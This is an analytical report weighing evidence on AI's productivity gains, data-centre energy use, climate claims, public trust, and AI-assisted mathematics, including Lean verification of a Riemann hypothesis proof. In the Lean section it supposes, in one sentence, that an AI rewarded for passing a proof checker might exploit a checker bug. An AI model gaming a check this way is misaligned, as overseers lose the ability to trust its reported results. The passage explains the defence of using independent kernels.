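Different inputs to Acemoglu's formula can produce very different forecasts. If AI could affect 50% of tasks, were profitable to use for 60% of those, and cut their cost by 30%, the formula would give a productivity gain of 9%. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published values into Acemoglu's framework. Their estimates of the increase in annual productivity growth ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points, with a middle estimate of 0.68, or about 7% over a decade. Goldman Sachs had predicted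 in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth.

Acemoglu relied on studies of tools from 2023 or earlier. AI can now do a good deal of work that those tools could not, which should raise both the share of tasks affected and the saving on each. He also left out most of what AI might do for scientific discovery, where the largest promised gains lie. But he is still right that the gain to an economy depends on how much of its work changes as well as on the size of the change, so even a large saving on 5% of tasks is a small saving overall. The studies of programmers suggest another reason for caution, because a large saving on one task can become a much smaller saving on the finished product.

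### Why the gains might come late, and when to check

People who expect large gains can reasonably answer weak early data by pointing out that technologies that change most kinds of work, such as steam power, electricity and computers, have usually taken decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David described this pattern in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations were selling electricity by the early 1880s, but American factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the machines where they were. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Computers also took time to raise productivity. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics,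 and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have argued that productivity can even seem to fall before it rises, a pattern they call the *productivity J-curve*. For example, an office of 100 people that handles 100 cases a day might assign five of them to redesign its procedures around AI, reducing output to 95 cases. Measured productivity falls by 5%, but the office has made an investment that the statistics omit because nobody can see or sell a better procedure. The investment was worthwhile if the redesign later lets the same 100 people handle 120 cases a day.

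If gains from AI come late, we would expect roughly flat profits in 2026, so flat profits don't refute a forecast of large gains. But they don't support the forecast either, because we would also expect them if AI never delivered much. Examples such as electricity are also chosen with hindsight, since few people write histories of technologies that failed to transform the economy as expected. And unless the argument includes a date by which the gains should arrive, people can use it to excuse any result for forty years.

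It does make predictions that people could check much sooner. If the gains depend on reorganisation, firms that bought AI and redesigned their work should do worse than similar firms for a year or two and then pull ahead, while firms that only bought licences should gain little. Many large firms began scaling up in 2025 and 2026, so the difference should be visible in their output per worker by about 2030. If the firms that reorganised first are no further ahead by then, it will seem much less likely that the gains are delayed by investment in reorganisation, and more likely that they are disappointing.

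National figures will take longer, because the £47 billion estimate covers a decade ending around 2035. If Britain gained 1.5 points a year from the start, output per worker would be 7% or 8% higher by 2030 than otherwise, enough to notice in a country where productivity has barely grown since 2008. If the gains followed a J-curve, most would come after 2030. In either case, economists would also have to measure how widely people had adopted AI, because the IMF's estimate assumed that Britain would fully embrace it.

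The government doesn't need to wait that long to check its own savings. Departments must deliver the £14 billion of efficiency gains by 2028–29, and they will adopt AI at different times anyway. The Home Office could give a tool to a randomly chosen half of its visa teams, then count the applications each half decides and the decisions a tribunal later overturns. The government's guide already includes some similar results. The guide says Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity, used an AI system to cut waiting times from 24 hours to under a minute and annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000. It doesn't compare the charity with a similar service that didn't use AI, but waiting times and costs are the right things to count.

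## Data centres, climate claims and public consent

A government department can cancel its licences for an AI office assistant if the tool saves less time than ministers hoped. A data centre, a building full of computers that run AI and other online services, is much harder to reverse. People who live nearby or share its electricity grid bear many of the burdens from the start, while much of the benefit is promised for later and would go to users around the world. AI companies often defend building data centres by saying that AI will cut more greenhouse gas emissions than it adds.

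### How much electricity data centres use

The standard figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports the IEA's estimate that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, after their consumption had grown 12% a year for five years. For 2025, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh, up 17%. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50%, while total electricity demand grew 3%.

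The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Reaching that would take growth of about 14% a year, a little slower than the 17% in 2025. If the 2025 rate continued, the total would be about 1,060 TWh. The agency thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment make the faster-growth scenarios less likely before 2030, but that growth could be higher afterwards.

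These totals include video streaming, file storage and everything else data centres do. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) cites an IEA estimate, which the agency calls highly uncertain, that AI accounted for roughly 15% of the demand. Companies publish little data that would help refine this estimate. In August 2025, Google released an energy figure for a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot, but it left out images, video and the training of the models (Axios, *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*, 2025).

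AI's total energy use can be huge even if each prompt uses very little. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, but that making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If someone replaces a chatbot question with an agent task that needs 1,000 times the energy, they will still use 100 times as much as before after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

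Data centres that use 3% of the world's electricity can still use a large share of one region's. In the United States, the IEA expected them to account for nearly half of all growth in electricity demand up to 2030. In Britain, developers have proposed about 140 data centres that could together need 50 gigawatts, which the IET, an engineering institution, says is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but grid planners have to decide which to prepare for.

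Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills depends on the grid and on who pays for upgrades. In a hypothetical town, the grid costs $100 million a year to run, almost all of it fixed, and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre buys another 200 gigawatt-hours. If the grid has spare capacity, the same cost is spread over more sales and the price falls to 8.3 cents. If the data centre needs new lines and power stations that cost $40 million a year, the price rises to 11.7 cents. If it then uses only half the electricity it asked for, the price reaches 12.7 cents. The town could avoid these increases by billing the company for the $40 million however much electricity it used. The IEA likewise says that extra demand can push prices either way and that policymakers decide how to share the costs.

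Google has invested more in clean energy than perhaps any other technology company, but its environmental footprint is still growing. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, its water use 34% and its greenhouse gas emissions 18%, the largest annual rise in emissions Google has reported. Most of that rise came from making chips, servers and other hardware. Google's reported emissions from electricity fell 3%, but Joshi explains that Google subtracts emissions based on its contracts to buy renewable power.

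### Where the 5 to 10% figure came from

Google's representatives said that "AI could mitigate 5 to 10% of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2030", a figure that recurs in the climate argument and roughly equals the European Union's annual emissions. They attributed it to research and said that achieving it required only scaling up applications that already worked.

The figure was useful in lobbying. *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (2023), by Google and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), set out to give policymakers a framework for supporting such uses. That December, Brandt and Lesser (2023), Google's sustainability chief and BCG's chair, argued in *Fortune* that policies to enable AI might be among the most effective climate actions available. According to Joshi, Google was still using the figure in an April 2025 policy roadmap for the European Union.

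Joshi followed the links back to a 2021 BCG article, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, by Degot, Duranton and colleagues. They estimated that AI can cut emissions by 5% to 10%, and gave "our experience with clients" as the basis. They then multiplied those percentages by the world's 53 billion tonnes of annual emissions to get a cut of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions". They didn't list the clients or explain how they had measured the reductions.

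The article describes two clients, and both cut their emissions by less than 5%. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, or about 230,000 tonnes a year. A large European oil and gas company cut them by 1% to 1.5%, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes. The oil company's figures imply total emissions of only about 350,000 tonnes, far too low for a major oil company, so the percentage presumably covers just part of the business. If the whole world cut its emissions by 1% to 3%, as these clients did, it would save between 0.5 and 1.6 billion tonnes. BCG had reason to expect larger cuts at other steelmakers, because this one had already made its operations more efficient, but that expectation is a forecast, not a measured result.

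Multiplying by all the world's emissions is even harder to justify. The total includes methane from cattle and carbon from cleared forests, and a system that reduces wasted heat at a steelworks has no obvious use in cattle farming. Companies that hire consultants to cut emissions are also probably keener than most to do so, and might have made some of the cuts without AI. BCG also sells this kind of work.

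The original article gave no date for the 5 to 10%. Later accounts added that it could happen by 2030 and described the figure as research. A consulting firm's impression of its own clients had become a global forecast for a date less than seven years away. Because the percentage never changed, people who repeated it could easily assume that someone had checked it.

### Joshi's audit of climate claims

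Joshi's review, which Beyond Fossil Fuels and other campaign groups supported, is the broadest check so far of the evidence for claims that AI reduces emissions. He collected 154 such claims from eight prominent sources. Four of the sources were from Microsoft, two were chapters of the IEA's 2025 report on AI and energy, and the others were Google's environmental report and a research article by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues.

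He recorded the strongest evidence that each claim cited:

| Evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic work | 26% |
| Corporate websites or reports | 29% |
| News media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished academic work | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Joshi's analysis measures how well the sources supported their claims, which isn't quite the same as whether the claims are true. A published simulation of a factory would count as stronger evidence than a company's meter readings from a real one. Joshi also counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions saved, so a trivial saving counts as much as an enormous one. *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, a press release from the campaign group CAAD, called 74% of the claims "unproven", which goes further than Joshi's finding that 74% cited no published academic paper.

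Still, some of the citations he followed were very poor. The IEA stated that AI tools could avoid up to half of construction material waste, but the reference led to a cost-estimating company's website that offered no evidence for the claim. The IEA's source for a 5% fuel saving at a cruise line was a maritime website that named no human authors.

Joshi also separated the claims by type of AI. He put 150 of them, or 97%, under "traditional" AI, such as software that forecasts wind or spots new vegetation in satellite images. Only four concerned consumer *generative AI*, the large general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images, and all four came from a single Microsoft document. He found no example of a consumer generative system leading to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. However, his "traditional" group includes narrow generative systems, such as a chatbot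 trained only on climate reports or a model that proposes new chemical structures, so his categories separate specialised tools from mass-market ones rather than old methods from new.

The distinction matters because mass-market systems probably use most of the energy. In scenarios by Schneider Electric, an energy technology company, generative AI uses between six and fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded Climate Change AI, complains that companies promote traditional and generative AI as a package when "we can have the former without the latter". If a city can use AI to time its traffic lights without another giant data centre for chatbots, the fuel it saves is not a reason to build one.

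General-purpose models may not stay separate from the specialised tools that save energy. They are getting much better at writing software and doing research, and a future one might design a better battery or run a factory's energy system. Companies could also argue that money from chatbots pays for their specialised tools. The first argument depends on discoveries that haven't happened yet, and the second depends on what a company would do with less revenue. Neither justifies counting the savings from existing traffic software as a benefit of future data centres.

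### What the IEA's scenario assumes

The IEA makes the most careful case that AI could cut more emissions than it adds. Its *AI and climate change* describes a "Widespread Adoption Case", in which factories, drivers and building managers take up AI tools that already exist. For example, better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's. Together, such tools would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is about four times what the agency expects all data centres to emit that year in its main scenario, and three times what they would emit if they grew much faster.

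In the main scenario, data centres would emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035, and a quarter of the savings possible with full adoption would cancel those emissions. In the faster-growth scenario, it would take a third. These thresholds would be higher if savings encouraged people to use more energy elsewhere, which economists call a *rebound effect*. The IEA's example is self-driving cars that draw passengers away from public transport. If rebound wiped out half of each saving, the thresholds would double to half of full adoption in the main scenario and two-thirds in the faster-growth one.

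The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure widespread adoption of energy-saving uses of AI, and that their total effect in 2035 "could be marginal". The obstacles include missing data, a lack of digital skills and equipment that isn't networked. In 2026 the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, but still only if people overcame the barriers. It also found that the energy industry was not yet taking full advantage of these uses.

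Even full adoption would save only 1,400 million tonnes, about 4% of the 35,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that the world emitted from burning fuel in 2024. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy journal, concluded that fears of AI supercharging climate change appear overstated, as do hopes that AI alone will solve it. The scenario also doesn't link the savings to data centres' emissions, which will occur whether or not a cement works in another country installs better controls. A government that wanted the savings could pay for the controls directly.

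### Google's best evidence

Google estimates in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that nine of its products helped people, cities and business partners cut 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times what Google itself emitted. None of the nine is a chatbot; they include features of Google Maps and Nest thermostats, according to Trellis, a publication about corporate sustainability.

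Some of these products can plausibly be compared with what would have happened without them. Google Maps can suggest a route that uses less fuel when the journey time is about the same, and Google can compare it with the route the driver would otherwise have seen. Google's *Accelerating climate action with AI* credits the feature with preventing more than 2.4 million tonnes of emissions in roughly its first two years. Another tool, Green Light, advises city engineers on traffic-light timing, and Google says early results suggest it can cut emissions at junctions by an average of more than 10%. Both services are useful, but according to a footnote to one of the driving estimates, nobody has independently verified the data.

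Climate claims for AI can credit it with emissions cuts that would have happened anyway. In its 2025 environmental report, Google claimed that its software for mapping sunny roofs would help partners cut 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times what running the software had produced. Joshi found in the footnotes that this figure covered all the emissions avoided by the solar panels on those roofs, not just the extra reductions due to the software. Many of the owners would have bought panels anyway. If the software had caused 5% of the installations (an invented share), it would have cut emissions by 300,000 tonnes. That would still be 300 times the software's own emissions, so it could be an excellent use of AI even though Google's claim would be 20 times too high.

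The same reasoning applies to the 41 million tonnes. If Google's products caused a third of those cuts, they cancelled out the company's emissions. Google could test this by switching on fuel-efficient routing in randomly chosen cities, or Green Light at randomly chosen junctions, and measuring the fuel used. But since the products are mostly specialised tools, even a good result would be weak evidence that the next data centre for general-purpose AI is worth its emissions.

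In April 2026, five Google executives replied to the company's critics in a letter, *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the environmental benefits of AI "will vastly outweigh its costs" if people develop it responsibly and collaboratively, but didn't say how large the benefits would be or when they would come. They mentioned long-term bets on technologies such as nuclear fusion, and acknowledged that "success is not guaranteed". The IEA's scenario leaves out breakthroughs of this kind, so it could prove too pessimistic.

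They also pointed to things Google can do now. It had signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from higher electricity bills, a promise residents can check much sooner than one about fusion. In 2025 it also agreed to buy a record 12 gigawatts of clean energy. Technology companies signed around 40% of corporate deals for renewable power that year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

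### What people say about AI

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the industry would quickly lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy for AI unless AI improved things such as health, education and public services. This is a better test than the climate claim because it ties energy use to results people care about. But Nadella didn't say how much improvement would be enough, or who would decide.

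American surveys suggest that public consent is weak. The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. Pew also found that 57% rated AI's risks for society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high.

Gallup and Bentley University got a milder answer in May 2025 when they asked about 3,000 adults whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Most chose equal amounts, and 31% chose more harm, down from 40% in 2023. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly had risen from 21% to 31%. The two surveys are compatible, since a person can think AI has done about as much good as harm so far and still worry about where it is heading.

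Opinion may have hardened since then. Wilkins's openly hostile article *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (2026) links to Pew research from August 2026, which found young American adults increasingly wary of AI and worried that it will take jobs. Wilkins also describes political strategists writing anxious memos about the backlash against data centres.

That backlash has reached local government. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, reports about 40 local American measures to control data centres and lists power use, cooling water, noise and household bills as the reasons. In one of the clearest disputes, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to its expected water and power use. The developer continued outside the city with a new design that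 needed far less cooling water. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, but that is weaker evidence of public anger than a council vote, because a grid can run short of capacity even if everyone welcomes the data centres.

Residents can reasonably object to a project even if its total benefits far exceed its costs. Suppose a data centre is worth $2 a year to each of 100 million users and costs each of 10,000 neighbours $500 a year in noise, higher bills and lost property value. The benefits total $200 million a year and the costs $5 million, but each neighbour still loses $498 even if they all use the service. The company could compensate them in full if it could collect 2.5% of the benefits from its users. If the $200 million is only a forecast, the case for paying the neighbours in advance is stronger, because otherwise they bear a certain loss while the gain to the company and its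 users is still uncertain.

### Undelivered benefits or lost control

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI explain public distrust of AI companies differently. Amodei said in August 2026 that the companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. At a conference held by the news company Semafor, Altman said, according to Kiến Thức, that the industry's big mistake was to advertise cures, lower costs and higher productivity without addressing people's fear that they will have to give up control of their future to get them. He compared people in such a future to camels that are well provided for but serve a system others control, and he accepted that the fear was well founded.

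If Amodei is right, people who get something useful from AI should come to trust it more, whereas if Altman is right, many of them should stay worried. Pew found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34%, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI barely moved, from 52% to 50%. That fits Altman's explanation better. But the rise in trust that Gallup measured over the same two years fits Amodei's. ChatGPT use is also a weak test of his explanation, because he had greater benefits in mind than help with rewriting an email.

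Pew's 2025 survey has better evidence on control. About six in ten adults said they wanted more say over how AI is used in their own lives. Two-thirds thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, while about three-quarters thought it should play none in advising people about their faith. Most of these people evidently want AI's benefits in some parts of life and want to keep it out of others, which is close to what Altman described.

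The two men also agree more than short summaries of their views suggest. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* quotes Amodei blaming a "crisis of trust" on the public's suspicion that those in power in business and government are looking for new ways to cheat them. A cure alone would not reassure someone with that suspicion, because they would want to know who owned it and what it cost. Both explanations also suit the men who gave them, since undelivered benefits would call for building more AI, and an executive can address fear about the distant future with a speech.

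Neither explanation covers much of what happens at a council meeting. A cancer drug wouldn't reduce the noise from cooling fans, and a resident who objects to a higher electricity bill isn't necessarily afraid of machines taking over. But control does matter there in the ordinary sense of having a say in the decision. Tucson's residents had one through their council, and the developer changed the cooling system after losing the council's vote.

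### The drug industry as a test

The drug industry allows a rough test of Amodei's view, since it has been delivering medical benefits for a century. In February 2019, a poll by the health research organisation KFF found that 59% of Americans thought the prescription drugs of the previous 20 years had made people's lives better, but 79% called the cost of drugs unreasonable. That August, Gallup asked Americans to rate 25 industries, and the drug industry came last. 27% viewed it positively and 58% negatively, so many people must have valued the drugs while disliking the companies.

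Covid-19 vaccines offered a rough test of whether delivering an enormous benefit is enough to earn trust. The pharmaceutical industry's positive rating in Gallup's poll rose to 34% in August 2020, when the vaccines were still in trials. By August 2023, after they had saved a great many lives, the rating had fallen to 18%, the lowest Gallup had recorded. Fights over vaccine mandates and drug prices probably explain much of the fall, and nobody knows what the rating would have been without the vaccines. Still, the fall suggests that the benefit alone was not enough.

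About four in five Americans nevertheless took at least one dose. People can accept a product from an industry they distrust if they need it and someone else has checked it, and regulators had reviewed large randomised trials before anyone could sell the vaccines. Similarly, if AI companies cured a major disease, patients might seek the treatment and still oppose a data centre nearby. The IEA thinks public acceptance will depend on showing that AI helps to provide affordable, secure and sustainable energy, including locally. For a family living beside a data centre, that could mean a regulator who publishes the project's effect on their energy bill each year and can make the company pay if the bill has gone up.

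## Mathematics and science, where some claims can be checked quickly

In mathematics, outsiders can sometimes settle a claim about AI within days, because a proof is either valid or not, and they can check it without a laboratory or a trial. People who live beside a data centre, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether it was worth having. In October 2025, OpenAI staff claimed a mathematical breakthrough that turned out to be mostly a literature search. Thirteen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude of the most famous open problem in the subject, and that claim held up.

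### The Erdős claim of October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to catalogue them all on a website that marks each one as open or solved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Mark Sellke, a mathematician, first posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 model had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then went further, announcing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

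Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reports that Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that when his site lists a problem as open, it only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about that already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

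The correction came within days, whereas journalists took more than five years to expose the weakness of IBM's Watson for Oncology. Bloom knew what his own label meant, and anyone could look up the papers containing the solutions. It was also unusually clear that the ten problems would have had solutions without GPT-5.

GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that the person who maintains the catalogue had missed. A mathematician can waste months on a problem that somebody solved decades ago in an obscure journal. OpenAI's staff would have been right if they had claimed only that the model found these papers.

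Some commentators drew a much broader conclusion. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The episode showed only that staff had misdescribed a literature search. That was a good reason to distrust their next announcement, but poor evidence about what the next models could do.

### A test with 68 open problems

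Bloom later helped build a proper test, a set of 68 problems that were all open in August 2026 (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). He chose them from the 652 open problems on his site for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. To score, an AI system must prove or disprove a problem's statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

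Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample that cost $218 to find, and proved another for $247. The other four models solved none.

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, usually with more money, and these raised the total to five problems solved at least once. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. All the attempts together, including 172 on problems that Astra never solved, cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved. Someone who saw only the five proofs and their prices might think that Astra can solve a major open problem for a few hundred dollars. When a company announces a solution without saying how many problems it tried, readers can't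 work out the cost per problem solved.

The 3% score may also understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The written proof could cite a deep result in a sentence, but nobody had yet put that result into Lean's library, so the Lean version had to prove it from scratch.

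Epoch concludes that AI breakthroughs on such problems are "real but still fairly uncommon". Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI's false claim less than a year earlier, estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the test began.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the flaws in an internal audit and had released about half of the results without full verification.

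Outsiders hadn't yet read most of the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals, about 0.4%, can't be taken as the error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he said only seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal verification.

OpenAI disclosed some things that companies often hide. It warned that unverified results might contain errors, and it published how many problems the model attempted and how much computing power the model used. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro, the company's top consumer product.

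A specialist may need weeks to check a manuscript that takes three hours to generate, and OpenAI left most of the checking to others. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That first group would have excluded the three faulty manuscripts, none of which came with Lean code.

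### What Lean checks

Checking a proof with Lean takes four stages. First, someone writes the theorem as a precise statement in code, using definitions from a library. Human experts have reviewed the definitions in the main library, Mathlib. Second, a person or an AI system writes the proof, also in code. Third, Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps. Finally, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones and a few basic axioms. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

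The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one people care about. Buzzard's post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right, but it covers all the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false.

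That mistake would do little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author would soon notice. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote Fermat's theorem for positive numbers but added the condition that c is smaller than a. Then aⁿ is bigger than cⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a careless author could announce that Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

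Experts can usually catch this by reading the statement if it is short, but some statements are long. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of a huge theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The Lean code that accompanies a paper may prove something other than the paper's main result. Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code didn't even state the main theorem. In one manuscript, the claimed result would settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the main result, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume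 it does.

Lean, like other software, can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how one bug, since fixed, made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. An AI system rewarded for passing the checker might find and exploit such a bug without anyone intending it. The usual protection is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another.

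### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers whose real part is ½.

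Alpöge built on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude calculated how many of them the proof needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his own account of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

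He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable proof. A mathematician who disbelieved the note could therefore ignore it and test the code, and many did. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct, on four grounds:

| Possible failure | What the communities did |
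|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Relied on Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two independent tools compared what it proves with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof has a gap or exploits a bug | Several independent checkers tested the exported proof |

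Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is about a line long. It excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, as well as the point 1, where the zeta function has no true value and the library has to assign one. It then requires every remaining zero to have real part ½. The statement leaves very little room for a mistake like the one in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The independent checkers were essential because Alpöge's code ran on Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug that Trail of Bits described. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a kernel written in Rust accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. He also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a one-line "proof" that assumes the hypothesis as an extra axiom. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran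 his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, but people don't have to take his word for the results. He published the files and commands, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks.

Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that the figure was a joke. On 25 November, other Anthropic staff published a version in about 76,000 lines of code. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day and found no errors.

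The Guardian and other established news organisations reported the confirmation, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By early December, the proof had about as much support as computer checking can give, but mathematicians still didn't understand it. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, told reporters he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account of the ideas with help from three AI systems, but parts of it are missing.

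The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Anthropic had a great deal to gain from the result, since its shares had begun trading the day before Alpöge announced it. Such an interest is a good reason to discount a company's promise to cure diseases. It hardly matters here, because a false proof would almost certainly have failed the independent checkers. Passing them is strong evidence that the proof is correct, regardless of who wrote it.

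### Proteins and an enzyme

Most of science has no equivalent of Lean, but protein biology had something close. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 measured shapes by 2020.

Since 1994, researchers have also run CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give each team only the amino acid sequences. Contestants therefore can't look up the answers the way GPT-5 did with the Erdős problems. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in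 Chemistry.

AlphaFold is therefore evidence that AI should do well in other parts of science where researchers have a large, consistent set of data and a fair way to test predictions against answers kept hidden from the AI. It is much weaker evidence for fields without these, including most of drug discovery.

It is harder to judge Anthropic's claim that Claude helped to discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Reuters reported the announcement on 23 September 2026. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

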